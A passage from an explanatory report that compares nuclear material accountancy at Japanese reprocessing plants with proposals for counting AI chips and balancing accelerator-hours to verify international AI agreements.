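The operator must next estimate the plutonium outside the tanks. In the pulsed columns, plutonium is moving between two liquids, so a single sample would not represent the total. The evaporator also runs continuously. JNFL built scale models of both to develop formulas that estimate their contents from process data. Cipiti and colleagues expect such estimates to have errors of at least 3 to 5%, but they consider that acceptable because the columns hold much less plutonium than the tanks before and after them, and a 5% error on 10 kg is half a kilogram.

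The remaining material is in pipes, pumps and filters. Safeguards specialists call this the unmeasurable inventory, and the operator estimates it from the flow and the engineering design, or from readings in connected vessels.

The operator uses these figures to calculate the MUF for the period. One month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so an error in it changes both months' MUFs by the same amount in opposite directions. If the operator overstates the January closing inventory by 3 kg, the January MUF comes out 3 kg too low and the February MUF 3 kg too high. Inspectors who looked at February alone might suspect a theft, so they need to look at the MUFs for successive months together.

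### Testing a series of balances

Sequential tests do this by carrying evidence forward from one balance to the next. Cipiti and colleagues use Page's test, which keeps a running score S:

S₁ = MUF₁

Sᵢ = max(Sᵢ₋₁ + MUFᵢ − k, 0)

Each period, the inspectors add the MUF to the score S and subtract an allowance, k, for ordinary error. The score cannot fall below zero, so a run of apparent gains early in the year does not hide a later loss. The inspectors raise an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

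If k is 3 kg, h is 12 kg and there is no measurement error, a thief who takes 16 kg in one month in the middle of the year raises the score from zero to 13 and sets off the alarm at once. If the thief takes 5 kg every month from the start, the monthly scores are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, so the alarm sounds in the fifth month, after 25 kg has gone. A thief who takes 2 kg a month never sets off the alarm, because the allowance is larger than the monthly loss, and by the end of the year the thief has 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

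Lowering k or h would catch smaller losses but raise more false alarms. Cipiti and colleagues choose the two values by simulating a plant where nothing is taken and adjusting them until the false alarm rate is acceptable. They apply two versions of the test together, one tuned to sudden losses and the other to slow ones.

### Watching the tanks

Solution monitoring is the continuous recording of level, density and temperature in the tanks. Inspectors use it mainly to check that the plant is operating as the operator says it is. When one tank empties into another, the fall in the first should match the rise in the second. If 500 liters leave and 480 arrive, inspectors can ask about the difference that day, without waiting for a material balance. They can also compare each transfer with the usual pattern, since a tank that empties at an unusual time or rate may be sending solution somewhere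 else.

Inspectors at Karlsruhe began doing this by hand, copying events from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The readings came from the operator's own instruments, but Ehinger and Johnson note that falsifying several charts consistently would have taken great effort. At Rokkasho, the operator's control system covers hundreds of vessels, and the IAEA judged that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards. Inspectors took part in calibrating those vessels and watched three full calibration runs for the most important ones.

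A volume reading does not show what the liquid is, so somebody could replace plutonium solution with the same volume of another liquid. Cipiti and colleagues call this a substitution loss. They propose instruments that shine light through the solution and infer the plutonium concentration from its color spectrum, to within 1 or 2%. With these and the volume readings, an operator could close a plutonium balance every day or even every hour. Laboratory measurements are too slow for that, because Rokkasho's plutonium product tank has a five-day cycle and the laboratory needs more time afterward.

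The proposal is for domestic safeguards, where a government checks a company. In international safeguards, the government itself may be the suspect, and inspectors must be able to show that nobody altered the operator's data before they received it.

### Sudden and slow losses

In a simplified version of Rokkasho, the chance that near-real-time accountancy detects a loss of 8 kg depends heavily on a few assumptions. The simplified plant's throughput is 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, spread evenly at 667 kg a month. The table gives the chance of an alarm after such a loss, for two levels of error in the monthly balance and a 5% false alarm rate for each test. When the loss is spread over the year, inspectors test the sum of the twelve monthly figures.

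| Error in a monthly balance | 8 kg in one month | 8 kg over a year, errors independent each month | 8 kg over a year, same error every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (6.7 kg) | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.3% (2 kg) | 99% | 31% | 9% |

Monthly balances will almost certainly detect a sudden loss of one significant quantity if the error is 0.3%, which is an optimistic assumption, but will probably miss it if the error is 1%.

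Slow losses are hard to detect under either assumption because some of the measurement error is systematic. Random errors differ from month to month and partly cancel over a year. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated tank, shift every balance in the same direction, so more frequent balances do not reduce them. If all of the 1% error were random, the yearly sigma-MUF at Rokkasho would be about 23 kg instead of 80 kg. Estimates of what the method can do therefore depend on the assumed share of systematic error.

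Detection also depends on how many false alarms inspectors tolerate. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a 46% chance of at least one. To keep that chance at 5% for the whole year, inspectors must raise the alarm threshold, which lowers the chance of detecting a sudden loss from 33% to 8% in one case and from 99% to 91% in the other.

The table also leaves out errors in measuring the inventory. If 500 kg of plutonium were in process at each cutoff and the operator knew each figure to within 1%, the two inventories alone would contribute an error of about 7 kg, however short the period. Dividing a month into ten-day periods shrinks the error in the flow, but once the inventory error dominates, further division gains very little.

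Published judgments follow the same split. Cipiti and colleagues expect their frequent balances to be useful mainly against shorter diversions, and accept that measurement error will limit the detection of very long ones, which they say "has always been the case for safeguards". They do expect frequent volume and mass balances to detect slow theft better than monthly and yearly balances when the thief removes solution without replacing it, because volume and mass measurements can be accurate to 0.1% or better. For slow theft by substitution, they rely on the monthly and yearly balances. This division is plausible, but it leaves the slow substitution of a few kilograms to the balances least able to detect it.

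Ehinger and Johnson are more pessimistic about commercial plants. They write that everybody involved always recognized that the available measurements had "inadequate sensitivity and reliability to statistically detect the diversion of a significant quantity".

### The record at Tokai

The longest experience with near-real-time accountancy comes from Tokai. The plant began operating in the late 1970s, and an international program soon afterward tested ways to safeguard it, including this method. Researchers had studied the method there since 1978, but the IAEA did not put it into use until 1991.

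It did evaluate the monthly MUF faster, but inspectors found the software awkward, and its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. A bigger problem was that the operator could not supply reliable estimates of its own measurement errors. Every statistical test above compares the MUF with sigma, so if sigma is wrong, the false alarm rate and the detection probability are wrong too. An operator who overstates the errors also makes a real loss look like normal measurement error, which gives inspectors a reason to establish the errors independently.

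Taking a full inventory at the cutoff time was also hard because the plant kept running. The operator had to follow set rules for moving as much solution as possible into tanks where it could be measured, and the inspectors had limited time to verify the inventory. The IAEA kept one inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever the plant was running, and sent more for the monthly check.

Many of the problems arose because Tokai's designers had not planned for safeguards. Engineers had to add the instruments later, and some were never practical. For example, an automatic sampling system that inspectors could trust would have been too intrusive and expensive to install. The IAEA's improvement plan for the plant began in 1987 with 28 items and took about ten years.

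### The critics and the IAEA's reply

MIT physicist Marvin Miller argued against relying on accounting at large plants in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990). The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that opposed civil use of plutonium, published the paper. Using the 3.3 sigma rule and an error of about 1%, Miller found that a plant of Rokkasho's size could lose more than 30 significant quantities a year before accounting would reliably detect the loss.

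Edwin Lyman, a physicist who worked at the same institute and later at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has added evidence from operating plants. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai, and the operator could only estimate the amount. The operator later recovered most of it. In 2003, the Japanese government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had, over 25 years, measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received according to reactor calculations. After officials allowed for radioactive decay and plutonium in waste, 59 kg remained unexplained.

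Neither case is evidence of theft, and the second is partly due to inaccurate reactor calculations. But both show that discrepancies of several significant quantities can persist for years at a plant that inspectors visit constantly, as Miller's arithmetic predicts.

The IAEA's reply is that it does not have to rely on accounting alone. Ehinger and Johnson describe a program at Rokkasho meant to give assurance of "Operations as Declared". More than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras cover the plant. Inspectors can visit selected points at short notice, take random samples and look at operating records. They can also test waste for elements such as neptunium, americium and curium, whose proportions would change if the operator ran the process in an undeclared way. An on-site laboratory analyzes their samples, and a system tracks each vial from the laboratory to the sampling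 point and back.

A thief would have to defeat several of these measures at once, including some whose timing is unpredictable. The tank's records would have to agree with those of neighboring tanks, the cameras would have to miss the removal, and the radiation detectors would have to show nothing unusual. The 6% figure for the yearly balance does not reflect how difficult this would be.

The reply's weakness is that it depends on knowing every route out of the plant. The IAEA could not verify all the relevant design features at Rokkasho, so it prioritized, checking some fully and others at random. Inspectors traced the critical pipes before workers closed the radioactive cells, but they did not always maintain continuity of knowledge of what they had verified. Rechecking the accessible pipes would be very difficult, and other pipes are now out of reach.

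The IAEA shares some systems with the Japanese authorities or the operator to save money and space, so it has to make sure that the state could not defeat them by combining its knowledge of the systems with the operator's help. Most of the joint systems had few protections against this at first, and adding them later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that each party should have its own instruments wherever possible. They also advised against showing the operator or the state any inspection data before the operator has declared its figures, because the operator could adjust the declaration to match.

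The reply also gives inspectors no good way to recover from a failure. If the cameras over a plutonium process area fail, inspectors can measure the material again, but the new balance has the same error as before. Surveillance makes it harder to steal material unnoticed, but after a failure it cannot settle whether 8 kg is missing.

### A plant that has yet to open

Rokkasho processed spent fuel in trial runs between 2006 and 2008 but has never operated commercially, so estimates of its MUF at full throughput are projections. In January 2026, the government aimed to complete the plant by the end of March 2027, after 27 postponements, according to Jiji Press' *柏崎刈羽、今月２０日にも再稼働＝事故後初、「原発活用」加速へ* (2026).

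JNFL finished its explanations to the regulator in June, according to a headline in the Saitama newspaper 埼玉新聞, *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). A Kyodo report that the newspaper carried on 3 July, *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026), describes the plant as still under construction. An official of Japan's energy agency had told the governor of Aomori prefecture, where the plant stands, that completion might slip again. The governor asked for a new schedule that the company could realistically meet.

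Meanwhile, the spent fuel is staying in reactor ponds, where inspectors can count it, but those ponds are filling up. The pond at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's No. 6 reactor was 88% full when *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reported on the reactor's restart.

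## Whether chips meet the conditions for item accounting

The spent fuel in Japan's reactor ponds is easy to count because each assembly is a large, numbered object that stays in one piece. AI chips are also solid objects, and their makers number them, so item accounting seems to suit them. Inspectors can reach chips, unlike the fuel in a running pebble-bed reactor. It is less certain that the items would stay intact, because data centers repair and replace hardware all year. Whether an item stays intact depends on what the account treats as one item.

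### Chip, board, server or rack

A die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a package with memory and solders the package to a circuit board. Technicians plug the boards into servers, commonly eight to a server, and mount the servers in racks. Some recent designs come as a complete rack of 72 accelerators.

Even the word "GPU" needs a definition. Nvidia's recent models have two dies in one package, and in 2025 the company announced a rack of 72 packages that it called NVL144 because it was counting dies. A treaty that capped GPUs without defining them would leave open whether that rack held 72 GPUs or 144.

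The table shows how many items inspectors would have to follow at a hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators.

| Item | Number at the site | Effect of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 100,000 | Only a factory or specialist workshop can replace it |
| Board | 100,000 | Technicians replace the whole board |
| Server with 8 accelerators | 12,500 | Keeps its number while the boards inside change |
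| Rack with 72 accelerators | 1,389 | Keeps its number while boards and servers change |

Racks would be the easiest unit to count, since inspectors could seal 1,389 doors instead of reading 100,000 numbers, but repairs would break many of the seals. If 2% of the accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace 2,000 boards, or about 38 a week. If the failures were random, technicians would have to open about three in four racks, or one in seven servers, at least once a year. The number on an opened rack or server would no longer reliably identify the chips inside, just as the label on an opened fuel assembly no longer reliably identifies the fuel.

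The board is a better unit because it is the smallest part that data center technicians normally handle, and it stays whole until it fails. The account can record the server and rack as the board's location. Sealing would still work for equipment that nobody needs to open, such as spare servers in a warehouse. Inspectors could treat each sealed crate as one item, like a drum of fresh fuel pebbles.

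A workshop can solder a different package onto a board without changing the board's serial number. The account therefore needs an identifier for the package as well.

The choice of unit makes little difference to the number of random checks. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are missing and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the loss. By the IAEA's sampling formula, they would have to check 230 boards, or 229 servers if the thief took whole servers. If the thief took one board from each of 1,000 servers, checking 29 servers would be enough, but inspectors would have to open them and examine all 232 boards, because the numbers on the outside of a server don't show whether a board is missing.

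### Stickers, stored numbers and keys

The simplest identifier is a serial number printed on a server's case or on the board inside. An inspector can scan it, but usually has to open the server first if the number is on the board. The label is not tied to the chip itself, so anyone who can peel it off can move it to other hardware.

Boards also store a serial number electronically. Nvidia's management software can list the serial number of every GPU in a server, along with a longer identifier that isn't printed on any label. The operator could send this list to a verifier every day without opening any equipment. But the operator controls the computer that produces the list, and could alter the software to report boards that left the building months ago.

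Cryptographic attestation is much harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and publishes or certifies a matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. The random number is new each time, so an old answer cannot be reused. Nvidia has built such keys into its data center GPUs since the H100 (2022) so that customers can confirm that the hardware they use is genuine. The key is in the package, so it stays with the silicon when a workshop changes the board.

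The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that present chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. A cheap computer holding the key could then answer identity checks in the chip's place. A smuggler might not manage this, but a government might, and an international agreement has to check governments.

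Attestation also depends on the manufacturer's list of keys. If China's government suspected that an American chipmaker was working with Washington, it could not rule out that the company had issued extra valid keys. Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese chipmaker.

An inspector on site can do more than a remote verifier. The inspector could choose a server at random, unplug its network cable, ask each accelerator to sign a number, and time a calculation too heavy for an ordinary processor. Like the glow test for spent fuel, the calculation would expose an empty box, but it would not show which accelerator was present if someone had copied the key.

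### Declaring every chip

The most detailed design for a chip inventory is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). It describes what would be possible with methods that nuclear treaties already use, and is explicitly not a policy proposal. States would declare the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would declare the machines that make the chips. Data-center-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

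Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declaration and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator could excuse a missing chip by claiming to have shipped it the day before, so Baker suggests requiring every chip to stay at a site for a minimum period. Inspectors would also count the chips in server rooms and check some of their identifiers against the declaration. Meanwhile, colleagues would watch the exits so that nobody could move hardware out of a room before the inspectors reached it.

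An operator could also remove a working chip from the account by reporting it as scrapped. To prevent this, inspectors could watch chips being destroyed, or the rules could require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete. Storage would work because chips lose value quickly enough, whereas plutonium remains usable in a weapon for many years.

To estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year, Baker uses this formula:

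n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the detection probability, M is the number of chips that a serious violation would need, N is the total number of chips, and F is the number of inspection rounds a year. The formula is a slightly more cautious version of the IAEA's sampling formula. Baker assumes one round a year, a detection probability of 90%, and 2.5 billion chips, far more than the world had. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips annually if a violation required 10,000 chips for a year, or 58,000 if it required 100,000. According to the same appendix, the IAEA's yearly work covers roughly 140,000 items in stock-takings, plus 25,000 seals.

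The number of checks needed is close to 2.3 × N/M, where M/N is the share of the world's chips that a violation would need. With 20 million chips in the world and a violation of 10,000, about 4,600 checks would be enough. If better algorithms reduced the violation to 1,000 chips, inspectors would need about 46,000 checks.

M has the same role as the significant quantity of plutonium, but it has no agreed value and depends on how long the chips run. Ten thousand chips running for a year do as much computing as 120,000 chips running for a month. If 10,000 is about right, one chip is a far smaller fraction of M than a spent fuel assembly is of a significant quantity, but a larger fraction than a spent pebble is. Item accounting could tolerate a few missing chips and would still show which ones they were.

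Giving inspectors access would take some of the inspected party's chips out of use. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If a violation takes 10,000 chips, inspectors would examine 0.023% of all chips each year, and the loss would be 0.023% × 100/365, or 0.006% of total chip time. Even if AI chips produced the whole of gross world product, this loss would be only three times the estimated 0.002% of gross world product lost when nuclear inspections interrupt electricity production.

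The figure of 100 chips is the weakest part of this estimate. A large training run divides one calculation among thousands of chips that wait for each other's results, so removing one can hold up the rest. If each examination stopped 10,000 chips for a day, the loss would be 0.6% of chip time. Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by examining chips that were already down for maintenance, as long as they also examined some others at random, or by using remote signatures for most checks.

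Sampling from a list cannot reveal a chip that was never listed. The IAEA has long had the same problem with undeclared nuclear facilities. According to Baker, its inspectors have investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites in four countries. Intelligence agencies prompted the investigation in three of them, and in the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

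Baker therefore wants the account to begin at the chip factories, where instruments on the machines would record production and inspectors would watch for undeclared shipments. MIRI likewise recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, partly because the chip supply chain has few producers. But a production record started today would not cover chips already sold. Their owners would have to declare them, so the opening inventory would be the least reliable figure in the account.

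The appendix tentatively rates the whole system as highly reliable, with at least five layers of checks against hidden chips and three against tampering. That rating is based on the success of similar methods in nuclear treaties, and nobody has tried the system on chips.

### Who would collect the lists

Someone would also need the authority to demand a declaration. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 IAEA tools could have an AI equivalent. One of them is the physical inventory listing, the itemized list of nuclear material that a facility submits to the IAEA. The AI version would be a Hardware Inventory Report, which a developer or data center operator would submit confidentially to a verification body, listing its chips, ordinary processors, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

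The extra hardware could serve as a cross-check. An operator that declared 20,000 accelerators at a site with cooling for 50,000 would need to explain the difference. Networking equipment also gives some idea of how many chips can work together on one job.

Krawec rates the idea as conceptually sound but low in feasibility for now, because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report, and no such body exists. Krawec rates a public database of news and company announcements as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers is rated between the two.

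The obstacle is legal authority, which a national government can have without a treaty. The United States already sets conditions on chip exports and could require foreign buyers to report the chips they hold. This would leave out chips inside the United States and chips made elsewhere, but it would create part of an inventory years before an international body existed.

### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

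Export enforcement has already tested item accounting on chips, and the best-documented case went badly. In August 2025, the compliance team of Super Micro, an American server maker, checked equipment bought by a customer in Southeast Asia and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China.

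The indictment, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026, describes a customer that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants allegedly prepared false documents naming the customer as the final user, and a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. Thousands of non-working replicas took their place. Before a later inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras recorded two men allegedly using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas and their boxes.

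One of the two, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. The charges against Liaw and the third defendant remain allegations, and prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

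If the allegations are true, the August account balanced, with zero material unaccounted for (MUF), because the auditors counted non-working replicas as the servers listed in the books. The count did not verify identity, because the identifying number was on a sticker and nobody had established that the object behind it could compute. A non-working replica cannot sign a random number or complete a calculation, so switching on a few servers chosen at random would probably have exposed the scheme, although AI servers need more power and cooling than many warehouses can supply.

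A Taiwanese indictment alleges a smaller diversion, in which 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. With that many missing, an inspector who asked to see four servers at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one gone. A small sample would therefore have been enough, provided that the inspector visited at short notice and used a test that a dummy would fail.

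On-site inspections are scarce. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. Avellar recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports and suggests accrediting private auditors to do some of the inspections. The August count shows a danger in that arrangement, since an auditor who works for the seller has less reason to check carefully. Auditors could also direct a video tour remotely, but Avellar notes that video tours are easier to stage than visits and that AI can now produce false video.

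### Locating chips from a distance

A verifier can check a chip's location without visiting by timing its replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed answer within 5 milliseconds of being asked can be at most 500 km away. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem closer only if someone has extracted its key and put another device that signs with that key near the server.

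The method works only when a chip is running and connected. Avellar notes that it reveals little during shipping and warehousing, which is when the Super Micro servers allegedly disappeared. A verifier could investigate any chip that had not reported within, say, three months of delivery, but this would flag some honest buyers who were still waiting for a building or a power connection. Avellar would use timing checks first and send inspectors or request video when something looked wrong.

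There is little public evidence that the industry could track individual chips on a large scale. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking that the proposed Chip Security Act would require. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's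 Doubts* (2026). Foster said that the company put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The bill would accept on-site inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found location signals to be the cheapest option, Infobae reports. The version that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler would have time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is consistent with the IAEA's practice of inspecting fuel factories on unannounced dates, and a smuggler with enough notice could set up dummy servers.

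Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, but it still had to pass. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it.

### Weighting unlike chips

An account of fuel assemblies can be converted into kilograms of plutonium, but chips have no natural common unit. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, while the H100 reaches 989 trillion. A site with 10,000 A100s therefore has the peak capacity of about 3,200 H100s. A limit on the number of chips would encourage everyone to replace old ones with new ones.

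Analysts often deal with this by converting chips into H100 equivalents, but it is hard to choose what to compare. The next table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and each chip's memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits.

| Chip | Peak operations a second, 16-bit | Weight by operations | Memory speed | Weight by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
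| A100 (80 GB) | 312 trillion | 0.32 | 2.0 TB/s | 0.61 |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 1 | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 0.15 | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |

Training depends heavily on operations per second, while generating text with a finished model often depends more on memory speed. A thousand H20s are therefore equivalent to about 150 H100s for training and perhaps 1,200 for generating text.

Safeguards have a weighted unit of their own, the effective kilogram. The IAEA defines it as follows:

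- For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms.
- For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment.
- For uranium between 0.5% and 1%, it is the weight multiplied by 0.0001.
- For depleted uranium at 0.5% or below, and for thorium, it is the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

One effective kilogram is thus 625 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment, because 625 × 0.04² = 1. It is only 1.23 kg at 90% enrichment, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235. Because the enrichment is squared, the same amount of uranium-235 counts for more when it is concentrated. The 25 kg of uranium-235 in the 4% uranium count as one effective kilogram, but would count as 22.5 if enriched to 90%.

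The effective kilogram lets a single rule cover very different materials. For example, a site outside the listed types of nuclear plant counts as a facility if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. The unit does not replace the basic account in grams or the significant quantity. Chip weights could work similarly. Inspectors would inventory chips individually and use the weighted total to decide which sites must be declared and how often to visit them, so a dispute over the right weight would not affect whether the inventory balanced.

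Chip weights would be harder to keep up to date than uranium weights. Enrichment is a physical property that a laboratory can measure, and the formula above comes from a 1972 IAEA document. The relative value of chips would change with new chips, new software and new ways of training models. Companies can also design chips around a chip formula, as Nvidia did with the H20. An agreement could calculate separate totals weighted by operations, memory speed and the speed of connections between chips, then apply the highest. The weight for connection speed would resemble the squared enrichment in the uranium formula, because chips that exchange data quickly are more useful for a large training run than the same chips scattered across many buildings.

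### What a perfect count proves

If every identifier is genuine, every chip is in its registered place and the weights are right, the verifier can multiply a site's accelerator-hours by the chips' peak speed to get the most computing the site could have done.

For small sites, a ceiling on computation is enough. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, its fastest format. The ceiling has to use that rate because the European Union counts operations equally whatever their precision. At that rate, 150 H100s running nonstop for a year would do 9.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The verifier would not need to know anything about the chips' work. The owner could still combine several such sites or continue one model's training over two years, so the ceiling has to apply to everything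 the owner controls.

For a large site, the ceiling rules out almost nothing. At the same peak rate, 100,000 H100s could do 10^25 operations in about 14 hours. Even at a quarter of that speed, the run would take less than two and a half days, and the chip count would not show that it had happened or who was responsible. Avellar distinguishes checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and its use, and notes that American export rules do not yet cover access to chips through cloud services. A company that could not legally import a chip might rent access to it instead.

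Counting fuel assemblies proves more than counting chips because the plutonium is inside the assembly. If all 144 assemblies are in the pond and intact, nobody has made a bomb from their contents. Counting centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, is a closer parallel to counting chips. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for inspectors to count and number centrifuges, according to Baker. A centrifuge that never moves can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors at an enrichment plant also measure the uranium that goes in and comes out.

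## Accelerator-hours as a measured quantity

Just as inspectors at an enrichment plant measure the uranium as well as counting the centrifuges, a verifier of computing can supplement the chip inventory with a balance of hours:

accelerators × hours = hours explained by declared work + verified idle hours + unexplained hours

A hypothetical data hall with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator declares 8 × 10^23 operations of work, and the verifier confirms 60,000 idle hours. An H100 at its 16-bit peak does 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared work would take about 225,000 hours at full speed. Real jobs run well below full speed, so the verifier has to divide the 225,000 hours by a utilization rate to estimate the hours used.

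| Assumed utilization | Hours explained by declared work | Unexplained hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 642,000 | 18,000 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 562,000 | 98,000 | 14% |
| 50% | 449,000 | 211,000 | 29% |

The hall and its declared work are the same in every row. Only the verifier's assumption changes.

### Where the error enters

Every quantity in a plutonium balance is measured, but the left side of an accelerator-hour balance comes from the chip inventory, minus any accelerators that were out of service. Baker and colleagues suggest recording when the accelerators were running by putting an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing.

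Idle time is harder to establish than running time. A server without power does no computing, but an idle server that is switched on still draws some current, so the verifier has to rule out a light load.

An account of accelerator-hours has no stock to carry over, so it avoids a source of error that matters at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is the plutonium still in process when the operator closes the accounts. Almost all the error in a computing balance arises later, when the verifier converts declared operations into hours.

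More frequent balances would do little to reduce this error, which is mostly systematic. The same software keeps running on the same accelerators, so an error in the utilization figure carries over from one balance to the next. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization and the true figure is 40%, it will underestimate the hours used by the declared work by a fifth every week.

The operator also has some control over the error. A thief at a plutonium plant normally cannot choose how far off an inspector's scale will be, but a data center's engineers can make declared work run faster. If the verifier allows for 35% utilization and the engineers reach 50%, the declared work takes 449,000 hours but is counted as 642,000, which leaves the operator 193,000 hours for other work. Sigma-MUF, which is designed for random error, is therefore a poor guide here. The verifier needs to know the best utilization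 a capable operator could reach.

The remainder can also be negative. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the hall's declared work would need 749,000 hours, more than were available that month. In plutonium accounting, a small apparent gain may be due to chance, but a large negative remainder here means that the assumed utilization is too low or that the operator declared work that never ran. Every version of the balance therefore requires separate proof that the declared work took place, for instance from rerunning samples or from workload certificates issued by the chips.

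Baker and colleagues propose three ways to close the balance with sensors outside the chips. The verifier can assume that declared work ran efficiently, infer the number of operations from power draw, or match the chips' physical signatures to declared work.

### Assuming efficient execution

The efficiency method uses the conversion from the table above:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

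Utilization here counts only unique operations. The verifier sets the peak and the utilization high so that an operator who does better than expected gains few spare hours. A chipmaker could understate the peak to help its own government, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known reference chips, or removing its layers one at a time and scanning the circuits.

Setting the figures high can raise false alarms about honest operators who run less efficiently. If the hall's engineers achieve 35% and the verifier assumes 50%, the account shows 211,000 unexplained hours when the true figure is at most 18,000. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by using a utilization that similar operators have reached in practice, and by helping slower operators reach it. But that help would transfer technology, which governments may resist.

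Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Text generation accounts for much of the spread. A model first processes the whole prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer piece by piece, which leaves them mostly idle while data arrives from memory. A job of 10^22 operations takes about 5,600 H100-hours at 50% utilization and 281,000 at 1%. A verifier who assumed 50% for a job that ran at 1% would leave 98% of an honest company's hours unexplained.

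Utilization varies less in training, and Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly achieve around 50%. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, illustrate the remaining uncertainty. The main training run took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Meta gives 30.84 million H100-hours for training the model. These figures imply an average utilization of 35%, although Meta reported 38 to 43% during the run.

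At 43%, the declared operations account for 24.8 million hours, leaving 6 million, about a fifth of the total, unexplained. Meta probably spent many of these on restarts, failed hardware and later fine-tuning, and nothing suggests that it hid anything. But 6 million H100-hours at 43% is enough for 9.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so a verifier would have to ask about the unexplained hours.

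To account for accelerator-hours to within 1%, as inspectors hope to do with plutonium at a reprocessing plant, the verifier would need to know a utilization of 40% to within 0.4 percentage points. Meta saw throughput change by 1 to 2% between day and night while training Llama 3, so the time of day alone could introduce an error that large.

### Inferring operations from power

Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could measure a chip's power draw and work out how many operations it performed. The power method closes the balance in operations instead of hours. Baker and colleagues give the total as:

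total operations = ∫ power × operations per unit of energy dt

This means multiplying the power at each moment by the chip's energy efficiency at that moment, then adding up the results over the period. The verifier compares the total with:

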